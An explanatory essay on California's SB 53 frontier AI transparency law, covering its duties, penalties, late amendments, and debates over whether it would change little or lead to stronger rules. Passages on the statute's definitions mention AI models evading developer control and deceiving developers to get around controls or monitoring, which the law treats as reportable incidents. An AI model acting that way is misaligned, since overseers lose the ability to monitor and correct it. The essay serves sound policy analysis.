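# Predictions that California's SB 53 would be toothless, checked against its first year

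## What SB 53 requires and how it became a disclosure law

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a law on the most powerful AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that build the largest general-purpose AI models must publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, follow what they publish, and report certain accidents to the state. California sets no safety standard for them to meet.

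Because of that omission, people who tried in 2025 to predict what the law would do disagreed. Some expected it only to formalize what developers already did, and so to constrain nobody (the no-change forecast). Others expected it to make stronger rules easier to pass, through the evidence it gathered, the legal duties it created or the example it set (the first-step forecast). The law was a compromise, and it is hard to understand without knowing about the stricter bill that failed a year earlier.

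### The veto and the working group

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047. The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), but the governor vetoed it a month later, on 29 September 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on the later bill, gives a good short account of what SB 1047 would have done.

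SB 1047 would have covered models that took 10^26 computing operations to train and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and the bill prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors to check their compliance. A new Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance, set auditing standards and adjusted by regulation which models the law covered. If a model caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, the developer would have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first offence and up to 30 percent for a repeat.

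In his veto message, which the committee's analysis quotes at length, Newsom wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by looking only at the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, accepted that California might have to act alone, and wanted severe, clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He asked for a law with better evidence behind it.

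To get that evidence, he turned to three scholars: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published its final report on 17 June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill. It started from what the field calls the evidence dilemma, in which a government that acts early may write useless rules, but one that waits for proof may find that the harm has already happened. The report favoured policies that themselves produce evidence, an approach it called "trust but verify".

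The trust half of the phrase reflects the fact that developers know far more about their own models than any regulator does, so policy should draw on that knowledge and make companies publish it. The other half means that somebody independent has to check what the companies publish. Bommasani and colleagues based the need for checking on the history of other industries, chiefly tobacco companies that suppressed research on smoking and energy companies that kept much of their climate research from the public. They wrote that disclosure by itself "is often insufficient" to hold anyone accountable. They recommended tools including third-party evaluations, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events after a model's release. They also showed that there was little to check at the time, citing a 2024 index of transparency among major developers on which the average score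 for disclosing risk mitigations was 31 percent.

Until 9 July 2025, SB 53 was a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. That day, Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt it around the working group's recommendations, according to his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A week later, an Assembly committee added mandatory third-party audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). For a few weeks, the bill included both transparency requirements and audits.

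### Who must do what

As enacted, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) sorts companies into two tiers. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by shifting computing from the first training run to those stages. A large frontier developer is one that also had revenue above $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

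The revenue test is a curious choice given the law's origins. Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for looking only at the biggest models, and the working group had cautioned against thresholds based on company size because a small firm, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can build a powerful model. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, quoted that passage to the legislature in September 2025. Lawmakers kept the test anyway and imposed lighter duties on frontier developers with less revenue.

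All the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the statute defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, and the definition excludes risks from information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the law does not cover a chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice one at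 a time.

A large frontier developer must write and publish a frontier AI framework, the document in which it explains how it assesses and manages this risk. The statute lists ten topics for it. Several concern decisions about a particular model:

- what capability thresholds would signal a catastrophic risk, and how the developer tests for them;
- what mitigations it then applies;
- how it reviews the tests and the mitigations before it releases the model or uses it extensively in-house.

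Other topics cover the company's use of outside assessors, internal governance, response to critical safety incidents, use of national and international standards, procedure for updating the framework, and security for unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). The tenth topic is the risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents the mechanisms meant to oversee it.

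The second public document is the transparency report, due when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers must provide basic product information such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a means of contact. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps they took under their framework. Developers may put this information in a system card, a technical document that leading companies already usually issued with a new model. They may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the unredacted version for five years.

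Transparency reports cover only models that a company makes available to others. A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before release, and some of the worst risks could arise from that use. The law therefore requires large frontier developers to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

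Frontier developers, large or small, must also report critical safety incidents to OES within 15 days of discovering them. The term covers a short list of events, most of which involve actual injury or other harm. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports through Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, but OES is required to review only those from developers. OES may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

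### A standard that each company writes for itself

The most important requirement in the statute is probably that a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework. Before 2026, a company that published a safety policy and then ignored it might face bad press. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that does this violates the law, and the state can seek civil penalties.

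SB 53 requires developers to keep the promises in their safety frameworks but lets them decide what to promise. Suppose one developer's framework promises that outside experts will test, before release, whether each new model can help with biological weapons, while another's says the company will consult outside experts where it thinks this useful. Both have addressed third-party assessment. If each then releases a model that no outsider has tested, the first has broken the law and the second very likely has not. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee, said at the July hearing that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols", Bloomberg Law reported. According to her committee's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and has developers explain "whether and how" they manage the risk.

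SB 53 holds a developer to its current framework, but the developer can change that framework, including by weakening it. The developer must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

A separate clause bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. This clause is the closest the enacted law comes to the "verify" in "trust but verify", but it assigns no one to check whether a developer's statements are true. Apart from OES's review of incident reports, checking depends largely on employees, who are protected if they report violations.

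Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, and only against large frontier developers. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A developer can be penalized for not publishing or sending a required document, making a prohibited false statement, not reporting an incident, or not complying with its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the act sets no civil penalty if they don't. The act also gives the state no power to stop or delay a release, whereas SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing an unreasonably dangerous model.

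The maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Business groups still called it excessive. In their letter to the committee, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to a fine that large for what might be a paperwork error, and asked that companies first get 60 days to correct a violation.

### What the legislature cut in September 2025

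The bill that Newsom signed was weaker than the one that had gone through committee in July. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes, which it attributes to an effort "to address opposition concerns". These are the ones that bear most on the two forecasts:

| Provision | Before the late amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
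| Independent audits | Mandatory from 2030 | None |
| Critical safety incidents | Several types counted without actual harm | Those types count only if harm results |
| False or misleading statements | Prohibited | Prohibited, unless made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Subject to public disclosure | Confidential summaries to OES |
| Revenue line for a large developer | $100 million | $500 million |
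| Changes to who is covered | Attorney general could make them by regulation | Department of Technology advises the legislature |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |

Some of these changes are routine. A good-faith exception is reasonable in a law about predicting the behaviour of a poorly understood technology, where an honest assessment can easily prove wrong. The loss of the audits is more serious because they were the main provision for outside verification, and the committee's staff noted that the deleted text had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. Dropping contractors removed protection from the outsiders whom companies hire to test or audit their models. The September changes left the trust half of the formula mostly intact but weakened the verification half.

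SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, with no higher tier for repeated violations. The codified section in the California Legislature's *California Statutes* (2025) has the same cap. The penalty figure from before the amendment still appears in some descriptions of the law. The United States Studies Centre, for example, describes fines of up to $10 million for repeated violations.

With these changes the bill passed by 59 votes to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Anthropic, one of the developers it would cover, supported it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047 and presented it in his signing statement as a blueprint for other states. Wiener has since called the choice of the narrower law a mistake, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law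 didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

People close to the working group have stayed more hopeful. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because the law lets companies design their own practices while collecting the evidence that later policy will need. Cuéllar is a co-author, so this is partly the designers judging their own work. Ziosi and the co-authors, too, expect the law to need strengthening.

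### What falls due in January 2027

Much of the evidence the law is supposed to produce has yet to appear, because state agencies have a full year before they must report. From 1 January 2027, OES must produce an annual report for the legislature and the governor on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report will be anonymised and aggregated, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, lists the same deadline, recurring every January with no end date. The attorney general must produce a similar annual report on whistleblower complaints, also starting on 1 January 2027.

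The Department of Technology also has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, and it must make new recommendations every year after that. Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers needed less and less computing to reach a given level of performance. If that continues, a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will miss models as capable as those it first covered. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It took public comments until 1 June 2026. Its recommendations are not binding, and the definitions will stay the same unless the legislature votes to change them.

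A last report is due by the same date on CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academic and other public-interest research, but only if the legislature has funded the work.

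## The forecast that the law would change little

Gavin Newsom, who signed SB 53, summed up its critics' view when he said the bill "does a little, not enough". He added that he was just being candid. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation quoted him in its November 2025 paper, *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*.

Many people said something similar that autumn, but far fewer predicted what companies would do once the law took effect. These are different claims, because someone can think a law is much too weak and still expect it to change a good deal.

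### Critics and forecasters

Much of the best-known criticism of SB 53 contains no forecast. The headline of KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, published on the day of the signing, is a claim about who shaped the law, and it could be true whatever effect the law had. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* graded the statute against ten principles on a four-level scale. It rated none of them better than "partial" and concluded that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". That conclusion is about the text of the law and leaves open how companies would respond.

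In September 2025 the San Francisco Public Press published an account of how lawmakers had weakened the bill, and asked whether "trust but verify" had become plain trust. The state cannot see what companies redact from their published plans, whereas SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the full versions. The article also quoted Alexandra Tsalidis, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, which works on threats to human survival. She objected that a developer whose model weights are stolen need not tell the state unless somebody is hurt. She thought authorities should be told of a theft as an early warning, because whoever holds the weights can train the safeguards out of a model. Her objection implies a narrow prediction that California will not hear about some dangerous events in time to act. But she did not think companies would ignore the law. She called technology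 companies "very transactional" and said that even a low fine sends them a message.

Others made predictions about enforcement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, from September 2025, called SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047 and predicted that the state would depend on whistleblowers to learn whether companies were complying. Of the sceptics, Americans for Responsible Innovation came closest to forecasting no change. It expected enforcement to depend on media reports, insider tips and the attorney general's own suspicions, and so warned that the law "risks being enforced only in fairly egregious cases".

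Even so, it called SB 53 "a good first step for transparency". It criticized the idea that Congress, where an amendment can take years, might adopt the same text for the whole country. It raised less concern about California, whose legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could probably update the law when needed. Citing the paper as a prediction that SB 53 would achieve nothing in California is a misreading.

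Safety researchers and people close to them were often even more positive. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the law "a pretty great step" and expressed hope that later laws would build on it. The comments were more pessimistic. One reader guessed that the exception for statements made in good faith would be hard to overcome in court. Another predicted a change for the worse, expecting the ban on misleading statements to make companies say less about catastrophic risk, since saying nothing is the safest way to avoid misleading anyone. A third replied that the law forces companies to publish their frameworks and risk assessments anyway, and the second answered that it does not force them to say anything in interviews or blog posts.

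In *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open asked its users to forecast whether a court would stop California from enforcing any part of the law, rather than how much the law would change. The question opened on 26 December 2025, two weeks after President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws. At one point the crowd put the chance at 72 percent, up 13 points in a month. Although a blocked law changes little, a forecaster could have answered 72 percent and still thought SB 53 had real force. A ruling against one minor clause would have counted as a yes, and people have little reason to sue over a law that doesn't threaten them.

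The full forecast that companies would change little under SB 53 has to be assembled from claims that different people made. It is still worth assembling because those claims fit together.

### The argument, premise by premise

The full argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Each large frontier developer writes the standard that it must then meet.
2. Nobody independent checks whether it meets it.
3. The fines for failing are too small to matter to companies of this size.
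4. Few events will count as critical safety incidents, so the state will learn little from reports.
5. Therefore companies will go on behaving as they did before.

The first premise follows from the statute. A developer has to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics, but the approach can be weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that SB 53 would let a company say "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" because it does not think them important, which seems right. The group also complained that a developer could discover a substantial catastrophic risk in a system already in use and have no duty to reduce it. This is true unless the developer's own framework promises to reduce such risks. A company that said it did essentially nothing would have to post that statement on its own website, where customers, reporters and its own staff could read it,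 and it was uncertain whether any company would promise so little.

SB 53 gives nobody outside the company a duty to check, but insiders can, so "nobody checks" is too strong a reading of the text. A large frontier developer must run a channel through which staff who work on critical safety risks can report a danger or a violation anonymously. It must update the person every month on its response, and must normally pass the reports to its directors and officers every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that retaliation probably contributed to, for example, their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The Center for AI Safety added that older whistleblower law protects other employees who report a breach of SB 53. These provisions work only if someone inside notices a breach and is willing to report it, and nobody could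 know in 2025 how often that would happen.

The law's text also sets the maximum fine, but it doesn't show how the fine would affect companies' behaviour. The Public Press put the combined market value of the five companies it expected the law to cover (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) at nearly $5.7 trillion, against a maximum of $1 million per violation. It calculated that a company causing 50 deaths would pay $20,000 per life. That is a mistake, since SB 53 fines nobody for causing deaths, and Wiener's office stressed that the bill created no new liability for harm. The mistake arguably understates the sceptics' case. Tsalidis, by contrast, argues that some fine is far better than none, because with no financial penalty "there's absolutely no reason to comply". She may well be right that in-house lawyers treat a legal duty differently from a public promise, whatever the fine, but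 that is a claim about corporate psychology, which the law's text can neither confirm nor refute.

On incidents, the sceptics have the text mostly on their side. The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require that harm has already occurred:

- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorized access to model weights, if it results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
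- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury.

These are hopefully rare. The fourth kind of incident does not require any harm. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Such deception might be fairly common as AI agents take on more work. But the developer is the first to decide whether an episode "materially" raised the risk of a catastrophe, and a developer that prefers not to report can conclude that it did not. The premise that reports would be few therefore rests partly on a reading of the definition and partly on a guess about how companies would apply it.

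The weakest part of the argument is the step from its four premises to its conclusion. The premises, if true, show that SB 53 cannot force much change, but it follows that little will change only if companies do no more than the state can make them do. Some companies did more than that before 2026, publishing safety frameworks when the state could not make them do anything. Whatever motivated them (reputation, the worries of their own researchers, customers, the hope of heading off stricter rules) would still be there after the law took effect, and the law could strengthen it even if the state never collected a fine.

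### What supporters conceded and how they replied

Supporters of SB 53 accepted much of this. When Senator Scott Wiener rewrote the bill in July 2025, Encode AI (2025), a youth-led nonprofit that co-sponsored it, announced that it would codify voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said the same and was "thrilled" about it. In September, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Wiener's office, used almost the same words, stating that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". At a hearing on 11 September, the Republican legislator Diane Dixon asked how anyone could know that the bill would not stifle innovation, and Wiener answered that it was "very light touch". Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had used the same phrase in their analysis that day.

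The legislature made the same concession in the statute's findings, which acknowledge that the major developers have "already voluntarily established" writing and publishing frameworks as an industry best practice. In another finding, the legislature says that the aim is more transparency and that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise describes much of the law as codifying what major companies "already claim to follow".

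The word "claim" points to the supporters' first reply, because it leaves open whether companies were doing what they said. Turning their promises into duties changed nothing on 1 January 2026 if every company was already keeping them, but it could have an effect if some were not. According to the findings, there was also a second group, since "not all developers" report consistently and sufficiently. For a company that had published little or nothing, the law created a new task even if it only required what the leading companies already did. Encode AI and Wiener's office both called this levelling the playing field.

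Anthropic said that SB 53 would put in place standards it already followed. It also argued, in a passage quoted in IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, that without the law AI companies could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes time and money, and a company that keeps testing while a rival stops will release its models later. Each company therefore has a reason to cut back, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did, unless the same duty binds them all.

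Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that under SB 53 a company can discard a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy". The company must justify the change publicly, but the law does not stop it from making the change. Nor does the law stop a competitor from promising less from the start. It levels the playing field only in that every large frontier developer has to publish something, which is rather less than Anthropic's argument requires. The rest of that argument depends on companies being embarrassed to explain publicly why they now promise less, and a company whose rivals have just done the same may not be embarrassed much.

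Anthropic's argument makes the no-change forecast harder to test. If competition was pushing companies to cut back their commitments, a framework that stayed the same throughout 2026 might be an achievement of the law, but a sceptic would take it as evidence that the law changed little. One partial check is to compare promises that SB 53 makes enforceable with promises on subjects it leaves out, such as harms too small or too gradual to count as catastrophic. If companies kept the first sort and abandoned the second, the law was probably part of the reason.

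"Codifies" also understates what the law adds, because parts of it had little voluntary practice to codify. Wiener's office described the duty to report dangerous deception by a model as the first of its kind in the world. It also contrasted SB 53 with the European Union's AI Act, under which companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency; California requires less detail but makes the plans public. Anyone who expects no change has to explain why the deception reports, the public plans, and the confidential summaries on internal use that go to OES will contain nothing useful. They could argue that developers also write the summaries, but that is a different argument from saying that SB 53 ratified existing practice.

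The reactions of SB 53's opponents are weaker evidence of its likely effect than they seem. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, warned of "sweeping restrictions" that would chill entrepreneurship, which suggests that it expected the law to matter. Albergotti (2025), in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, argued more plausibly that AI companies opposed even this modest bill because they feared it would lead to further laws. They could therefore have opposed SB 53 while expecting the law itself to cost them little. After the reduced bill passed, Meta called it "a positive step", KQED reported. Sceptics could cite this as support, but a company can welcome a rule it finds affordable even if the rule has real effects.

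### What the forecast leads one to expect

In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Reason Foundation preferred SB 53 to SB 1047, which it considered heavy-handed, but still expected SB 53's value to depend on its execution. The forecast that the law would change little is a prediction about that execution, and it can be made specific enough to be proved wrong.

Under this forecast, companies would publish their voluntary policies from 2025 as frameworks under a new title, adding a few paragraphs on whichever of the ten topics they had not covered. Developers that had no policy would publish a thin one. The wording would probably also weaken, with "will" replaced by "may" and "where appropriate", because a careful lawyer will want fewer firm promises once breaking one is illegal. If that happened, the law would have made the frameworks slightly worse. Firm commitments that a company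 had never made voluntarily, especially on its internal use of models, would count against the forecast.

If this forecast is right, transparency reports should look like the system cards that the leading companies were already issuing, and OES should receive few incident reports. Receiving no reports would prove little by itself, because that would also happen in a year with no serious incidents. A better test is whether SB 53 required anyone to tell the state about dangerous events that became known in some other way, through the press or a company's own announcement. If it often didn't, Tsalidis's worry about stolen weights will have come true.

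If the forecast is right, there should be no penalties, or penalties only for flagrant violations, as Americans for Responsible Innovation warned. The number of penalties is again ambiguous, since perfect compliance would also produce none. It would support the forecast if outsiders could point to an apparent breach and nothing happened to the company. It would count against the forecast if the attorney general acted on a breach that was not obvious, or if a company changed its conduct because it feared he would.

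The forecast is least informative about later laws. If legislators treat SB 53 as having dealt with the problem, other states and Congress will copy its disclosure rules and leave out audits and minimum standards, which is the outcome Americans for Responsible Innovation was trying to prevent at the federal level. But the argument about self-written standards and small fines doesn't rule out the opposite. A law that barely affects the companies it covers in its first year can still make the next law easier to pass, either by showing that regulation does not ruin the industry or by failing visibly.

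## The forecast that the law would lead to stronger rules

Supporters of SB 53 often called it a step. When Senator Scott Wiener announced the expanded bill in July 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called greater transparency "an important step" in a press release from Encode AI, and the Future of Privacy Forum reported that supporters saw the finished law as a critical first step. The forecast is that SB 53 makes stronger rules easier to adopt, but few of these supporters said what those rules would be or when they would come.

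### What supporters predicted

On 21 October 2025, three weeks after the signing, Wiener discussed what might come next on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). His only explicit prediction was "pretty good compliance", with some disputes over companies that redact too much. He did not predict stronger rules. He had no specific plans for 2026 but was confident that his colleagues would do good work on AI. Those he named included Senator Jerry McNerney, whose bill on independent safety assessments Newsom has since signed, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. When Wiener spoke of getting a "foot in the door", he was referring to CalCompute, the public computing cluster that still needed funding, and not to the law as a first step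 toward stronger rules.

Wiener may well have wanted more. He explained that SB 1047 had been a liability law, which "didn't fly", so SB 53 was a transparency law. He seems to have taken what he could get, but his explanation isn't a forecast that he or anyone else would get the rest later.

Newsom was more ambitious about the law's influence, and expected, or at least hoped, that it would spread. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, wrote that California could provide "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders" and that it was pressing the federal government to act on national standards. He did not suggest that anyone should go beyond SB 53, or promise that California would. If Congress adopted standards at least as protective, he wanted California to align with them while keeping the "high bar" that SB 53 had set. His description of the bar as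 high is hard to reconcile with his candid remark elsewhere that the bill did too little.

Anthropic (2025) came closest to naming a second step. Endorsing the bill on 8 September, it called SB 53 "a strong regulatory foundation" but said that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and mitigations, and that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes. Addressing each point would strengthen the law, but would not obviously lead to a safety standard written by the state. Anthropic praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and a company could support all three improvements while still wanting to write its own framework.

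The bill's sponsors had backed a stronger version than the one that became law. On 7 August, Encode AI (2025) and its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills cost. They stressed how little the bill asked of companies, and described its subject as risks that it aimed to "address and gather more evidence about". That version required outside audits from 2030 and let the attorney general change by regulation which developers it covered, so the rules could have become stronger without further legislation. The legislature cut both provisions a month later, which left any such strengthening to future legislators.

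The Future of Life Institute (2025) forecast on 3 October that, until strong federal standards existed, both blue and red states would "have no choice but to continue filling the void". But it gave federal inaction as the reason, which would push states to legislate whether or not California had passed SB 53.

### How a weak law might lead to a stronger one

Supporters' statements suggest that SB 53 could help by producing evidence, giving companies' promises legal force, prompting other states to imitate it, and building expertise inside government.

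People who forecast that the law would lead to stronger rules most often cite the evidence it would produce. Brookings describes California's plan as starting with transparency to build the evidence base for later regulation. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, said in a statement published by Senator Scott Wiener's office that SB 53 would help supply "all the evidence we need" for policy decisions. Suppose the published documents show that three of five developers test for a certain danger. A legislator could then propose making the test compulsory, and if an industry witness called it unworkable, she could point to the three companies that already run it.

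For the companies' documents to lead to stronger rules, they must be specific enough to compare, someone outside the companies must have time to compare them, and legislators must get the results before they vote. Brookings wondered whether the transparency reports would become boilerplate. Reason Foundation had the same worry about the confidential quarterly summaries on internal use, which companies must file even when nothing has changed, and warned of "bureaucratic sludge".

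The disclosure rules must also survive in court. Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested in the interview with Frazier and colleagues that somebody would challenge them as compelled speech. A Supreme Court precedent gives governments more freedom to require businesses to disclose information that is factual and uncontroversial, and a company's estimate of catastrophic risk may be neither. Wiener replied that, by this reasoning, the government could not require companies to file financial information for investors. He had previously seen San Francisco repeal his health warnings for sugary-drink advertisements because the city was losing in court.

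If several years of honest reports showed little danger, legislators would have good reason to leave the law alone. So the forecast depends on a guess that closer scrutiny of AI will reveal problems, as well as a guess about how legislators will respond. The first guess was reasonable in 2025 because, as Americans for Responsible Innovation noted, several companies had already warned that their models posed new biological risks or had found people using them in cyberattacks.

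The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but promises can also become duties in a second way. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in early September 2025, pointed out that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as "reasonable care". In a negligence case, an injured person must show that the company took less care than it reasonably should have, and its competitors' practices are relevant evidence. A legislature or regulator could use the policies similarly. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that federal agencies identify the best practices among companies' commitments and make them minimum standards.

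All this depends on companies continuing to make firm promises. A lawsuit also needs an injured person, so for catastrophic risks it may not be possible until after a catastrophe. And if every developer promises little, the published frameworks could help the defendant instead of the plaintiff, because the defendant can cite other developers' frameworks to show that promising little is customary. A court need not accept that defence, since a whole industry can be careless.

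Many hoped that other governments would copy SB 53. Lima-Strong (2025) wrote in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that the law could serve as a template for other states if Congress did not override them, and Tran (2025) thought in *Governing Frontier AI* that it could be a blueprint for a national framework. Brookings argued that the law could have national effects even if nobody copied it, because companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states. It compared the law to California's consumer privacy act. Privacy is a discouraging precedent for influencing Congress, though. Wiener himself observed that California passed a data privacy law and a net neutrality law in 2018, and that neither had a federal version by 2025.

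Copying a weak law also spreads it without strengthening it, and can even weaken a stricter proposal. New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and the governor had not yet decided on it when Newsom signed SB 53. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the New York bill would have required incident reports within 72 hours, where SB 53 normally allows 15 days, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the bill also required companies to avoid releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risks. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, noted in October that the two states might end up with aligned rules. If New York aligned its rules by adopting California's text, its bill would lose most of what made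 it stricter. Imitation supports the forecast that SB 53 would be a first step only where another state starts from SB 53 and adds to it.

Finally, the law could lead to stronger rules by building expertise in the agencies. People who spend years reading incident reports should learn which ones matter, and could then help write a better law or enforce a stricter one. The Assembly committee's staff hoped that reporting would help close the knowledge gap between regulators and industry. This takes money, technically trained staff who stay, and an agency willing to do the work. Wiener called choosing an agency one of the most annoying parts of legislating, because agencies tend to protest that the work belongs elsewhere. He was happy with OES but said that getting there "was a process". The Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, so it has to persuade a legislature that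 may be busy with something else.

### Opponents who expected the same

Some people who disliked SB 53 seem to have shared the forecast. On 10 September 2025, Albergotti reported that AI companies opposed even this modest bill as the "first step down an onerous slippery slope", and that the White House saw it as another reason to block state AI laws. OpenAI had warned lawmakers that they could be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". The comparison fits the slippery-slope worry because CEQA, the California Environmental Quality Act, mostly requires public agencies to study and disclose the environmental effects of projects, yet lawsuits under it can delay new housing for years.

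The slope is Albergotti's description, and the companies mostly raised other points in public. On 11 August, OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they signed up to a European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, Transformer reported. After Newsom signed the law, OpenAI welcomed a path toward "harmonization with the federal government", according to Lima-Strong. The Chamber of Progress had urged a veto. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that the law regulated how companies develop AI, which he said could squeeze out startups, and he looked forward to a federal standard. The CTA (2025), a consumer technology trade association, had reminded Newsom in August that it supported his veto of "model-level" regulation the year before.

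Of these objections, McCune's comes closest to a fear that stricter rules would follow, because a state that has regulated development once can do it again more strictly. But he did not draw that conclusion. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained of "a poor precedent", but only about writing special whistleblower rules for a single industry.

What companies spent may be better evidence of their expectations than what they said. By early September 2025, Meta had started a political fund for California, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman were backing another, Leading the Future. Transformer described the aim of both as discouraging AI regulation. Companies this large are unlikely to have gone to such trouble over fines of $1 million, so they were presumably worried about a series of laws. But SB 53 was one of many AI bills at the time, so the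 spending does not show that they expected it to lead to the others.

### Stopping at disclosure

Reason Foundation likes SB 53 partly for what it leaves out. It argued that there are no agreed standards for what counts as dangerous behaviour in an AI model, so a state should build rules around demonstrated risks and leave companies room to experiment. The argument has some merit. If California required a particular safety test that turned out to measure the wrong thing, companies would spend money passing it and the public would trust the results, whereas a useless disclosure rule would mostly create unnecessary paperwork.

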